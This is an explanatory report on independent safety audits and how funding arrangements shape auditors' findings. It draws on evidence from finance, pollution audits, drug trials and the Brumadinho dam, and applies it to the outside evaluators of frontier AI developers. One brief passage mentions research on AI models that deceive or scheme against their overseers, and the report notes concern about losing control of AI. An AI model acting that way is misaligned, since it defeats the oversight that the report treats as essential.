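# Independent Safety Audits of Companies: Who Pays the Auditor, Non-Profit Auditors and Conflicts of Interest

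## What a third-party safety audit is and who can pay for it

A third-party safety audit is a check of a company's safety claims or conduct by a body that is neither the company nor its customer. A first-party check is a company inspecting its own work, and a second-party check is a buyer inspecting a supplier. Third-party checks are long-established and common in many industries. Accountants examine the financial statements of listed companies, and independent laboratories test electrical goods before they go on sale. Such checks are new in artificial intelligence. Since about 2023, a few small organisations have examined the models of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and in 2026 Illinois passed a law requiring audits.

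An audit involves three parties: the auditor, who examines the company and reports the findings; the company, which opens its records, premises or systems; and the users of the report, who rely on it without having seen the evidence. Users may be investors, insurers, regulators, businesses that want to buy the product, or families who live downwind of the factory. Audits are done for these users, but users seldom commission them. They are numerous and scattered, few could afford an audit alone, and each would benefit from a report that someone else had paid for. So someone else usually pays, often the company being audited.

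### Why outsiders want a check

The company knows more about its safety than outsiders do, and it gains if they conclude that it is safe. Either fact alone would be tolerable, because outsiders could ask the company if it had no stake in the answer, or allow for its stake if they could see everything it sees.

AI developers have both problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with more than forty authors, describes pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a product can launch on time. Miles Brundage, the lead author, who spent seven years at OpenAI, said in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) that nobody forced the companies to work with outside experts and that "they kind of write their own rules."

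Fuller disclosure would help only to a limited extent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the developer's view that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company therefore shows such material to selected outsiders and lets them report their conclusions. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the public accepting this instead of disclosure, but Brundage and his co-authors, who are more critical of the industry, also think that many details should stay confidential and that laypeople could not interpret them.

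A credible audit would also help buyers tell careful companies from careless ones. Careful safety work costs money, but a careless competitor can make the same claims without doing it. If buyers cannot tell the two apart, the careful company gets no reward for the money it spent.

For an audit to work, the auditor has to see more than the public does and have less to gain than the company does. It is hard to meet both conditions at once. Brundage and colleagues observe that a company's own staff have the access but lack credibility, while outsiders without conflicting interests often lack the access.

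### Audit, evaluation and certification

Brundage and colleagues use "audit" to mean a methodical examination of an organisation's records, activities, technology and claims by a qualified party. An audit provides assurance, which is a reasoned statement of how far others can trust what the company has told them, or of whether it meets a given standard. The auditor therefore needs something to check the company against, such as a claim, a law or a published rule.

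An evaluation is narrower than an audit. It tests what an AI model can or will do, though Brundage et al. also use the word for tests of organisations. A certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a published standard, and it usually comes with a certificate or mark that the holder may display. Many technology companies are certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security.

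Suppose a developer announces that its newest model will not help anyone build a biological weapon, and that no model goes on sale without the safety team's approval. An evaluator would have biologists press the model for help and record its answers. An auditor would also check whether customers get the version the biologists tested, when the safety team gave its approval and on what evidence, and whether an executive had overruled the team. The company could therefore fail the audit even if the model did well in the evaluation. A certifier would compare the findings with a standard and then issue or withhold a certificate.

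A reader also can't tell from the word "audit" how thoroughly the auditor checked. Brundage and his co-authors propose four levels of assurance, from the lowest, where the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, to the highest, where the auditor could rule out serious deception. In January 2026 they placed the best current practice in AI at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible. Accountants call a similar problem the expectations gap. The public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise much less than that and have a weak record of catching deliberate deceit.

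METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release, and some observers took it for an auditor. In 2024 METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or that it provided meaningful oversight, and that nobody should regard GPT-4 or Claude as having passed a METR audit. It described the work as informal trials of what an audit might involve, or as research done jointly with the companies. Confidentiality agreements covered all of the work, so METR was neither allowed nor required to tell outsiders what it found. The developers had not formally promised to consider the findings when deciding whether to release the models. METR also had too little access for a proper evaluation, let alone an audit. It tested early versions of GPT-4, could not fine-tune them (train them further for a particular task)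 and never had the version that OpenAI released.

METR gave up some prestige by making the correction, which is a reason to believe it. Using the word "audited" loosely is misleading, because a reader who hears that an outside body has "audited" a model will assume that the body could have raised an alarm, and in this case it could not. More official wording can be loose too. Anthropic reports that it signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", so a company can keep the pledge by using evaluators, without any audit.

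Some people in the field think that even the ambition is premature. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in her September 2026 essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove, and that no settled methods exist for measuring that risk. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge both the companies and the investigators. Brundage and colleagues concede much of this, since they too find company claims vague. They reply that an auditor can measure a company against outside standards, including informal best practice, without waiting for it to say something precise. How well this works depends on the standards, and Cotra is right that for loss of control there is not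 yet much to measure against. Auditors could start now on more familiar matters, such as whether a company guards its models against theft or follows its own approval procedure.

### Who examines AI developers today

Most of the organizations now doing this work are evaluators that have begun to take on parts of an audit. METR studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research focuses on models that deceive or scheme against their overseers. Six of its staff are to work inside OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a non-profit, studies how models behave and builds tools to do so. SecureBio assesses biological risks, and Irregular tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire, which studies the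 internal workings of models, alongside METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The consulting firm Accenture works as an evaluator for Anthropic.

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have each tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage founded, is a think tank that works on standards for audits but does not conduct them.

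The field is tiny compared with the AI industry. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised non-profits and government institutes together had perhaps a few hundred people working full-time on frontier AI.

### Four decisions that people run together

Arguments about an auditor's independence tend to become arguments about money. Money is one of four things that someone has to settle before a report appears:

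- who selects the auditor;
- who pays;
- who grants access to records, systems and staff;
- who controls publication.

A single party can hold all four, or different parties can hold one each. In an ordinary audit of a listed company's accounts, for instance, the company pays the auditor but must publish the auditor's opinion, favorable or not.

A recent agreement in AI is close to the reverse. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, sets out the terms of a six-week review of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. OpenAI pays Transluce no fee, although it covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. Even without paying a fee, OpenAI has some control over the review. It must approve each member of the team, and it decides on any request for further access. It can ask Transluce to remove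 non-public information from the report, and Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce may tell the public what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

METR's work with Anthropic also shows that a company can control what an auditor publishes without paying for the audit. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies. Yet Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of one of its safety documents, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), or to cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes. A larger study two weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives the evaluators' main conclusions in full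 but discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust, and a different funder would not have changed that.

### Conflict of interest and capture

A conflict of interest is a tie that gives an auditor a reason to report something other than what it found. The tie may be a fee, a shareholding, a hoped-for job or a friendship. The conflict exists even if the auditor writes an honest report. The clearest example is a contingent fee, which is payment that depends on what the audit concludes. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out such fees and requires anyone with a financial interest in a company to stand aside from its evaluation.

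Writers on auditing have conflicts of interest too. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular way of paying auditors, but they say insurers and regulators merit particular attention as payers. Two of the co-authors come from the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, and Kahn reported that it had given money to AVERI. Their argument may be sound, but readers should still know about the tie. In this case they can, because the paper lists its authors' affiliations and Brundage spoke openly about the gift.

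Capture is an overseer's lasting tendency to serve those it oversees. An outsider can often spot a conflict of interest in a contract before the work begins, but capture becomes visible only over a series of decisions in which the overseer keeps giving the industry the benefit of the doubt. Disclosure or one person's withdrawal can deal with many conflicts of interest, but neither does much about an institution whose staff have come to share the industry's outlook or whose survival depends on the industry's goodwill.

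An overseer can be captured by companies without taking any money from them. Brundage and his co-authors describe how this could happen in AI. Evaluators need the developers' cooperation to see the next model, so they may feel pressure to soften a finding that would put that cooperation at risk. Conversely, an accountant paid by a client has a conflict of interest from the start but may never be captured.

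### The six payers

Philanthropy and payments from developers together fund AI evaluators today. Other industries have tried a wider range of funding arrangements, and the table describes the six main ones.

| Payer | How the money reaches the auditor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Audited company | The company chooses an auditor and pays its fee (the client-pays arrangement) | Apollo Research, which generally asks those it works for to pay a market rate |
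| Common pool | A fund that no single company controls, usually filled by many companies, pays the auditors | Pollution audits in an experiment in Gujarat, India, where a central fund paid the auditors |
| Donors | Foundations and individuals give to a non-profit | METR |
| Certification fees | Companies pay for an assessment or for the use of a mark | The Marine Stewardship Council, a non-profit that charges for the use of its label on sustainable seafood |
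| State | Taxes pay for a public body | The UK AI Security Institute, with about £66 million a year |
| Insurers | The insurer inspects what it covers and recovers the cost through premiums | Hartford Steam Boiler, an American insurer whose engineers inspect boilers |

Auditors often mix these sources, and there are others. Brundage and colleagues also mention payments from businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They warn that there is little hard evidence on how well alternatives to the client-pays model work, and cite an experiment with pollution auditors in India as one of the few exceptions.

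In four of the six rows, much of the money ultimately comes from the companies being inspected, through audit fees, payments into a pool, certificate purchases or insurance premiums that cover the inspector's wages. The arrangements differ more in whether a company that dislikes a report can stop funding the auditor who wrote it. Under client-pays, it can do so by not renewing the auditor's contract. A company that pays into a well-run pool can't, because it keeps paying and has no say in where the money goes.

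## How payment by the audited company biases findings

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can get a favourable report without bribery. Both sides know that the company could hire a competitor when the contract comes up for renewal. This gives auditors a commercial reason to be lenient, and they can end up competing to provide favourable reports rather than accurate ones.

### Shopping, leniency and price

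Bias starts when companies shop around for a favorable auditor, a practice well documented in credit ratings. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower, or issuer, is to repay, and since the 1970s the issuer has usually paid for the grade. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) explains that before the 2008 financial crisis, an issuer typically owed the fee only if the rating was published, so it could look at a proposed rating, reject it and try another agency. Brian Clarkson, then president of the agency Moody's, acknowledged that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on", and investors could not tell which agencies had seen a deal but had not been hired. A 2009 draft of the paper cites a survey of investment professionals in which 11% of 1,940 respondents said they had seen an agency change a rating because of outside pressure or influence.

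An audit client can seldom preview the opinion like this, but it can go by its own experience and what other companies say, so auditors become known as easy or difficult. This reputation among the companies that pay for audits is separate from an auditor's reputation among the people who read its reports. If readers can't tell a careful audit from a careless one, only the reputation among companies brings in work. Bolton and colleagues cite a study consistent with this, which found that repeat bond issuers were more likely to stay with a rating agency that had rated them favourably early on.

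Prices then fall, because a company that only wants the certificate has no reason to pay for measurements, and an auditor who skips them can undercut one who doesn't. The careful auditor has to start skipping them too or find other work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes such a market in Gujarat, where highly polluting plants had to hire an auditor every year. A proper audit required three visits and laboratory analysis of the samples. Auditors and plants said that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, roughly $200 to $300, and the plants that disclosed a price had paid about 24,000 rupees on average. For most plants, both figures were well below the researchers' estimate of what the work cost, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings. When a technical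 agency repeated the measurements, 29% of the audits turned out to have falsely reported a reading below the legal limit.

Some clients look for strict auditors instead. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, note that companies often leave a local accountant for a well-known national firm when they first sell shares to the public, and argue that a known name makes the accounts more believable. Erinc, in a thesis essay written with Angela Pettinicchio, found that audit firms with better results in inspections by the US audit regulator were more attractive to clients. In both cases outsiders had some evidence of the auditor's quality, and the company had a reason to care about their opinion. In Gujarat the regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it checked most of them only as a formality, and a plant therefore gained little by hiring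 a careful auditor.

### The incentive as an inequality

Suppose an auditor has found something bad and can either report it or shade the report. Shading pays when

p × V > q × L

where p is the added chance of losing the client after an honest adverse report, V is the present value of that client's future fees, q is the chance of being caught and L is the loss if caught. The left side is the expected cost of honesty and the right side is the expected cost of shading. (Strictly, V should be the profit on the fees, since an auditor who loses a client is also spared the work.)

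Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chemical plant's future fees are worth $1 million to its auditor today. An honest adverse report would raise the chance of losing the plant as a client by 30 percentage points, so its expected cost to the auditor is 0.3 × $1 million, or $300,000. Shading the report has a 2% chance of being discovered, which would cost the auditor $10 million in damages and lost business, so the expected cost of shading is 0.02 × $10 million, or $200,000. On average, the auditor is $100,000 better off shading the report. The table shows the effect of changing one term at a time.

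| Change to the invented example | p × V | q × L | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300,000 | $200,000 | Shading |
| The plant has to keep its auditor for several years, so p falls to 0.1 | $100,000 | $200,000 | Honesty |
| The plant also buys consulting from the auditor, so V rises to $3 million | $900,000 | $200,000 | Shading |
| A second auditor repeats some of the work, so q rises to 10% | $300,000 | $1,000,000 | Honesty |
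| The contract caps the auditor's liability, so L falls to $2 million | $300,000 | $40,000 | Shading |

The term q is the most doubtful. Unless someone repeats the audit, a shaded report is usually discovered only after something has gone wrong, and then only if an investigator traces the failure back to the report. Where disasters are rare, an auditor can be careless for a whole career without being found out. This is a problem when auditing AI developers for catastrophic risks, because the event that would expose a bad audit may never happen, or may happen too late for anybody to learn from it.

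The inequality describes a temptation, and many auditors resist it because they take the job seriously. The temptation is stronger than the inequality implies if a reputation for leniency attracts business, because an auditor that shades its findings then gains new clients' fees as well as keeping those of the existing client.

### Whether reputation is enough

Defenders of having the client pay argue that an auditor sells credibility and would be foolish to risk it for one client. Linda DeAngelo, an accounting scholar, gave this argument its best-known form in 1981, and Simunic and Stein set out its steps. An auditor learns its way around a client's books in the first year, so later audits cost less to carry out. Expecting these savings, auditors bidding for a new client offer a first-year price below cost, a practice called low-balling. They earn the money back through later fees that exceed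 their costs. The auditor forfeits these profits if the client leaves early, which gives the client some hold over it. But the auditor earns similar profits from its other clients, and it stands to lose those if word gets out that it cheated. The profits from other clients therefore act as what DeAngelo called a collateral bond, a kind of deposit against bad behaviour. By this argument, a big firm should be more independent because it has more to lose.

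The hypothetical auditor above shows how much size could matter. Suppose exposure would drive away half of its other clients, each worth $1 million. If it has four other clients, L is $2 million and q × L is $40,000, which is less than the $300,000 that honesty would cost, so the auditor can expect to gain by shading its findings. If it has 500 other clients, L is $250 million and q × L is $5 million, so it can expect to lose far more by shading its findings than by being honest.

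Low-balling also means that a first-year fee below cost doesn't prove that the auditor skipped work. But it explains little about the prices in Gujarat, which were averages across plants. An audit firm there could also serve a plant for at most three years in a row, which left little time to recover an early loss.

Simunic and Stein had doubts about the theory, partly because nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall with experience in the way it requires. The case of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, was a harder test. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) recount in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that Waste Management, an Andersen client, overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, and that US regulators found Andersen had conspired to hide the accurate figures. Andersen also audited Enron and WorldCom, whose accounting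 scandals followed. Andersen had an enormous deposit at stake throughout, and eventually lost all of it when the firm shut down.

One explanation is that the people who decide what goes into a report don't bear the whole firm's risk. *Audit Office Size, Audit Quality and Audit Pricing* quotes the observation that Enron provided less than 2% of Andersen's national revenue from listed clients but more than 35% at the local office. Losing Enron would have been disastrous for the partners in that office. However, Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite two studies in which auditors reported more conservatively on clients that were large for their office, contrary to this explanation. Perhaps auditors are more careful with a big client because its failure would be highly visible. The evidence doesn't settle how much protection a firm's size gives, but Andersen's case shows that this protection can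 fail.

Bolton and colleagues (*Journal of Finance*, 2012) worked out more exactly when concern for its reputation keeps a rating agency honest. In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and the agency receives an imperfect signal about which it is. Only bad investments default, and not all of them do. An agency that receives a bad signal can report it and earn nothing, because the issuer won't buy the rating, or it can call the investment good and collect the fee. Investors discover the lie only if the investment defaults, after which they ignore the agency's ratings.

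The agency inflates its rating whenever the fee is larger than the future profits it expects to lose from damage to its reputation. This is the inequality above, where V is that one fee, L is the agency's future profits, and p is 1 because an honest bad rating is certain to lose the fee. In another invented example, if the signal is right 90% of the time and 20% of bad investments default, then q is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. The agency will lie for any fee worth more than 18% of the future profits it puts at risk.

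Reputation therefore limits ratings inflation only under some conditions. The model predicts more inflation in booms, when defaults are rarer and more investors take ratings at face value, and for large or repeat clients. It also predicts that two competing agencies can serve investors worse than a monopoly, because the issuer can collect ratings from both and publish only the favorable ones. *Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010) likewise finds that competition makes agencies more prone to inflate ratings.

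The model overstates the pressure on an ordinary auditor, who collects this year's fee whatever the report says. Bolton and colleagues find that paying a rating agency in advance would remove its incentive to inflate ratings, though issuers could still shop for a better one. Advance payment doesn't solve the auditor's problem, because the auditor still has to please the company to be hired again next year.

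The result about competition matters for AI. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, so a developer unhappy with one of them has few alternatives, which keeps p low. More commercial auditors would add much-needed capacity, but they would also make it easier to replace a strict one. Because only a handful of developers buy this kind of work, each developer is worth a lot of money to an auditor that charges for it.

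### Bias that the auditor does not notice

Max Bazerman of Harvard and his co-authors think that auditors who slant their findings usually haven't decided to cheat. In the 2006 paper, Moore, Bazerman and colleagues call the process moral seduction. Pressures to slant a conclusion build up gradually, and most professionals don't notice them and sincerely believe that outsiders exaggerate the problem. If that is right, heavier penalties will have a limited effect, because auditors who believe their own reports don't expect to be caught. An auditor's assurance that the fee made no difference is also weak evidence, even when it is sincere.

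Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether 139 auditors at a large US accounting firm would favour a company that hired them. Each read five hypothetical cases for which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those hired by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for the others. This difference appeared even though no real client or money was at stake and the auditors had just signed a consent form entitled "Auditor independence and bias", which might have put them on their guard. But the effect is fairly small, and when the auditors gave their own view of the correct figures, the two groups did not differ significantly.

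In a second experiment, the researchers recruited 112 people through advertisements and had them play buyers, sellers and their agents in the sale of a company. The agents first advised their own side, then wrote a valuation that only the experimenters would see. They would earn a $3 bonus if it came within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. On average, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuation by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

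The researchers had also varied whether the agents received a flat fee, a share of the outcome or the prospect of future business. This made no significant difference to the private valuations. In a third experiment, everyone received a flat fee, and the gap between the two sides persisted.

These findings suggest that people lean towards whoever they feel they are working for. Changing the fee alone may therefore not be enough to fix auditing, and who selects the auditor may matter as much as who pays.

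However, the agents' first task was to take sides, which an auditor is never supposed to do, and with 56 agents in six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of pay. The Gujarat experiment also gives reason for more optimism, because the same auditors reported more truthfully at plants where they were assigned at random and paid from a central pool.

### Evidence from bond ratings and drug trials

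The effect of client payment on findings is hard to measure because companies that choose one auditor may differ from those that choose another. A change in who paid for bond ratings in the 1970s allows a cleaner comparison. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

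When only Moody's charged bond issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, matching Moody's. According to Jiang and colleagues, the higher ratings lowered issuers' interest rates by about a tenth of a percentage point and saved them $51,000 a year in 1974 money. A general improvement in the economy can't explain the change, because Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout.

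S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had weaker credit and so more to gain. A general correction of overly strict ratings should have raised them across the board. The inequality predicts this selective rise, which is some of the best evidence available that the payer affects the finding. The higher ratings were not necessarily wrong, because S&P may have been too strict when investors were paying, and the study measures its ratings against those of Moody's, which already had a conflict of interest. The increase was a fraction of a grade, too small for anyone to spot by looking at a single rating.

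Medical research offers much more evidence, although a sponsored study is not an audit. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a systematic review, published by Cochrane, of 75 papers on drug and device studies. It found that studies with industry sponsors reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported favourable efficacy results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. For harms the ratio was 1.37, but the confidence interval, 0.64 to 2.93, was too wide to show a difference.

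Sponsored studies did no worse on several standard checks of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, so a reader checking the methods for flaws might have found none. But their conclusions matched their own results less often, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). This finding rests on only six papers. An auditor can likewise do every test correctly and still write a summary that is more favorable to the company than the tests justify.

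Some of the gap may have innocent causes, such as companies paying for trials mainly when they already expect a product to work. Sponsorship also doesn't always bias results in the same direction. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a meta-analysis of early research on cholesterol-lowering drugs, reports effects more than twice as large in the studies without industry money, although only three of its 49 studies were funded by industry alone. A plausible explanation is that a company deciding whether to spend heavily on human trials wants to know whether the drug works. Payment by the company does most damage when the company wants to use the report to persuade others.

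### The Brumadinho dam

In January 2019 a mining-waste dam owned by Vale collapsed near Brumadinho in south-eastern Brazil. The collapse released 12 million cubic metres of sludge and killed 270 people, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Four months earlier the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company working for Vale, had certified that the dam was stable.

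The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* describes the central allegation, that inspectors noted that the dam missed the required stability factor, a measure of its margin of safety. They then allegedly used new and faulty calculation methods that allowed them to declare the dam safe. TÜV SÜD says it "has no legal responsibility for the Brumadinho dam failure" and believes that the subsidiary and Vale complied with local laws and standards at the time (Claims Journal, 2021). The company no longer offers dam safety inspections.

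More than seven years after the collapse, the main cases were still open. The criminal trial of Vale and TÜV SÜD employees opened in Brazil in February 2026, with 17 defendants and hearings due to run into 2027, according to the human-rights group ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026). Munich prosecutors said in May that they expected to finish their investigation at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In a civil suit in Munich, about 1,400 claimants are seeking roughly €600 million from TÜV SÜD. Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026), a statement by the claimants' lawyers, reports that after hearings in late May the court was still examining whether the company was liable and planned to hear expert and witness evidence. It therefore remains unproven that commercial pressure influenced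 the certificate.

Even so, the timetable shows that courts can be a weak deterrent. A €600 million claim makes L very large, but an inspector deciding whether to sign in 2018 would have weighed the client's next contract against a loss that would come only if the dam failed and a court assigned blame many years later. At an illustrative discount rate of 10% a year, a payment due in eight years is worth less than half its face value today.

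## Independence rules for auditors the company hires: the record in finance and online platforms

Lawmakers who distrust company-paid auditors have usually let companies keep hiring and paying their auditors but restricted the other ties between them. Finance has the longest experience with such rules, and the European Union now applies a version of them to the largest online platforms.

### From Enron to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

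Enron, a Texas energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million in 2000 for auditing Enron and another $27 million for other services, including consulting. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, because its staff had shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost nearly all its clients and staff.

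Until Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, US accounting firms largely policed themselves by reviewing one another's work. The Act gave that task to a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), and wrote several independence rules into law. The EU tightened its own rules in 2014 with *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014*. Among other changes, companies must now replace their audit firm every ten years, according to EUbusiness.

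Under the incentive inequality, an auditor gains by shading a report when the future fees it expects to lose by being honest (p × V) exceed the penalty it expects for shading (q × L). Each safeguard in the table changes part of that comparison.

| Safeguard | Example | Effect on the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on financial interests and contingent fees | A US auditor may not own shares in a client or accept a fee that depends on the result | Removes gains from a favourable report other than keeping the client |
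| Limits on consulting | Sarbanes-Oxley stops auditors selling bookkeeping, valuations, systems design and several other services to audit clients | Lowers V |
| Cap on one client's share of income | An EU auditor that earns over 15% of its fees from one listed client, three years running, must discuss this with the client's audit committee | Raises L relative to V, because the auditor has more other clients to lose |
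| Rotation of the audit firm | EU companies must change firms after ten years, though countries may allow extensions | Lowers V as the deadline approaches |
| Rotation of the partner | The lead partner on a US audit must step aside after five years | Lowers V for that partner, and may raise q because a successor sees the work |
| Cooling-off period | A US firm may not audit a company whose finance chief worked on that audit within the past year | Delays the reward of a job with the client |
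| Appointment by an audit committee | Independent directors of a US listed company, rather than its managers, hire and dismiss the auditor | Lowers p |

Several of these rules would have made only a partial difference at Enron. A complete ban on non-audit services would have cut Andersen's annual income from the company from $52 million to $25 million, which was still a strong reason to keep the client. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, had come from Andersen, but he moved about ten years before the collapse, so a one-year wait would have changed nothing. Enron already had an audit committee, chaired by a former accounting professor. An audit committee addresses the conflict of interest directly by taking the power to dismiss the auditor away from the managers whose accounts are being audited, but it only helps if the directors want to hear bad news.

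Rotating audit firms has a similar weakness. Suppose an auditor earns the same fee every year and discounts future income at 10% a year. With no time limit, its future fees from a client are worth ten times the annual fee. With a ten-year limit, they are worth about 5.8 times the annual fee after the first year and about 0.9 times after the ninth. The limit therefore weakens the auditor's incentive to keep the client happy mainly near the end of the term. The auditor also still has a reason to maintain a reputation that appeals to other companies, which will be looking for new auditors more often. In Gujarat, false readings were common even though plants had to change auditors after three years.

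### Evidence on consulting bans and rotation

Research on consulting gives the bans only weak support. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies buying more non-audit services from their auditors were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts, a possible sign of manipulated accounts. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) tested a more direct consequence, whether auditors with large consulting fees were less willing to warn that a financially distressed client might fail. It found no significant link.

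*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) examined companies that later had to correct their published accounts. Corrections were not reliably linked to fees for designing financial systems or for internal audit work, two services Congress had just banned auditors from selling to the companies they audit. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor, which the law still allows with the audit committee's approval, had fewer corrections. Auditors may learn things about the client from tax work that improve the audit.

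These studies are observational, and companies that buy a lot of consulting differ in other ways from those that don't. The data also include corrections only for errors that somebody discovered. A consulting ban could still be worthwhile if it helps prevent rare disasters like Enron, an effect that a study of ordinary companies would struggle to detect.

The findings on rotation are mixed too. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used unusually good data from China, which showed the corrections that auditors demanded before companies published their accounts. Auditors demanded more corrections in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. This could be because partners work harder when a colleague is about to check their files, or because newcomers notice more. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation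 and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) used confidential PCAOB data from the United States. It found little sign that audits improved when a new partner took over, and no evidence that they got worse over a partner's five years.

Replacing the whole firm is more disruptive, because the new auditor has to learn the business. Italy has required it for decades. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that the quality of Italian companies' audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a compulsory change than later in the new auditor's term. Sarbanes-Oxley ordered a study of mandatory rotation for the United States, and in 2003 the congressional watchdog that carried out the study advised against rushing to adopt it. The PCAOB raised the idea again in 2011 and later dropped it. European legislators also wanted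 rotation to increase competition in a market dominated by four firms, one of the aims of the EU reform listed in ECMI's *Study on the Audit Directive*. Rotation could therefore be worthwhile in Europe even if it did little for independence.

### The PCAOB

Most of these rules reduce the temptation to shade a report. Outside inspection raises q, the chance of being caught. For US listed companies, the PCAOB re-examines a selection of each audit firm's work, annually for the largest firms and at least every three years for the others. It can also fine auditors or bar them from auditing listed companies, which raises L.

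The PCAOB is a private non-profit corporation that Congress created and funded through a compulsory levy. Each year the board sets a budget, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, must approve. The PCAOB bills all but the smallest listed companies in proportion to their stock-market value, and brokers pay a smaller share. The amount a company owes does not depend on which auditor it hires or what the inspectors find. Auditors generally may not give a clean opinion to a company that has fallen behind on the levy. For 2027 the board has set a budget of $350 million, which still needs the SEC's approval, according to Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*.

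The best-known result of an inspection is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Such a deficiency doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. Inspectors also choose mostly risky audits, so these rates are probably higher than the rate across all audits. The figures below come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, by Ho and Flook.

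| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined (the "Big Four") | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The error rate across all audits the PCAOB inspected was 39% in 2024, down from nearly half in 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). These rates are high for a profession that has faced regular inspection for two decades.

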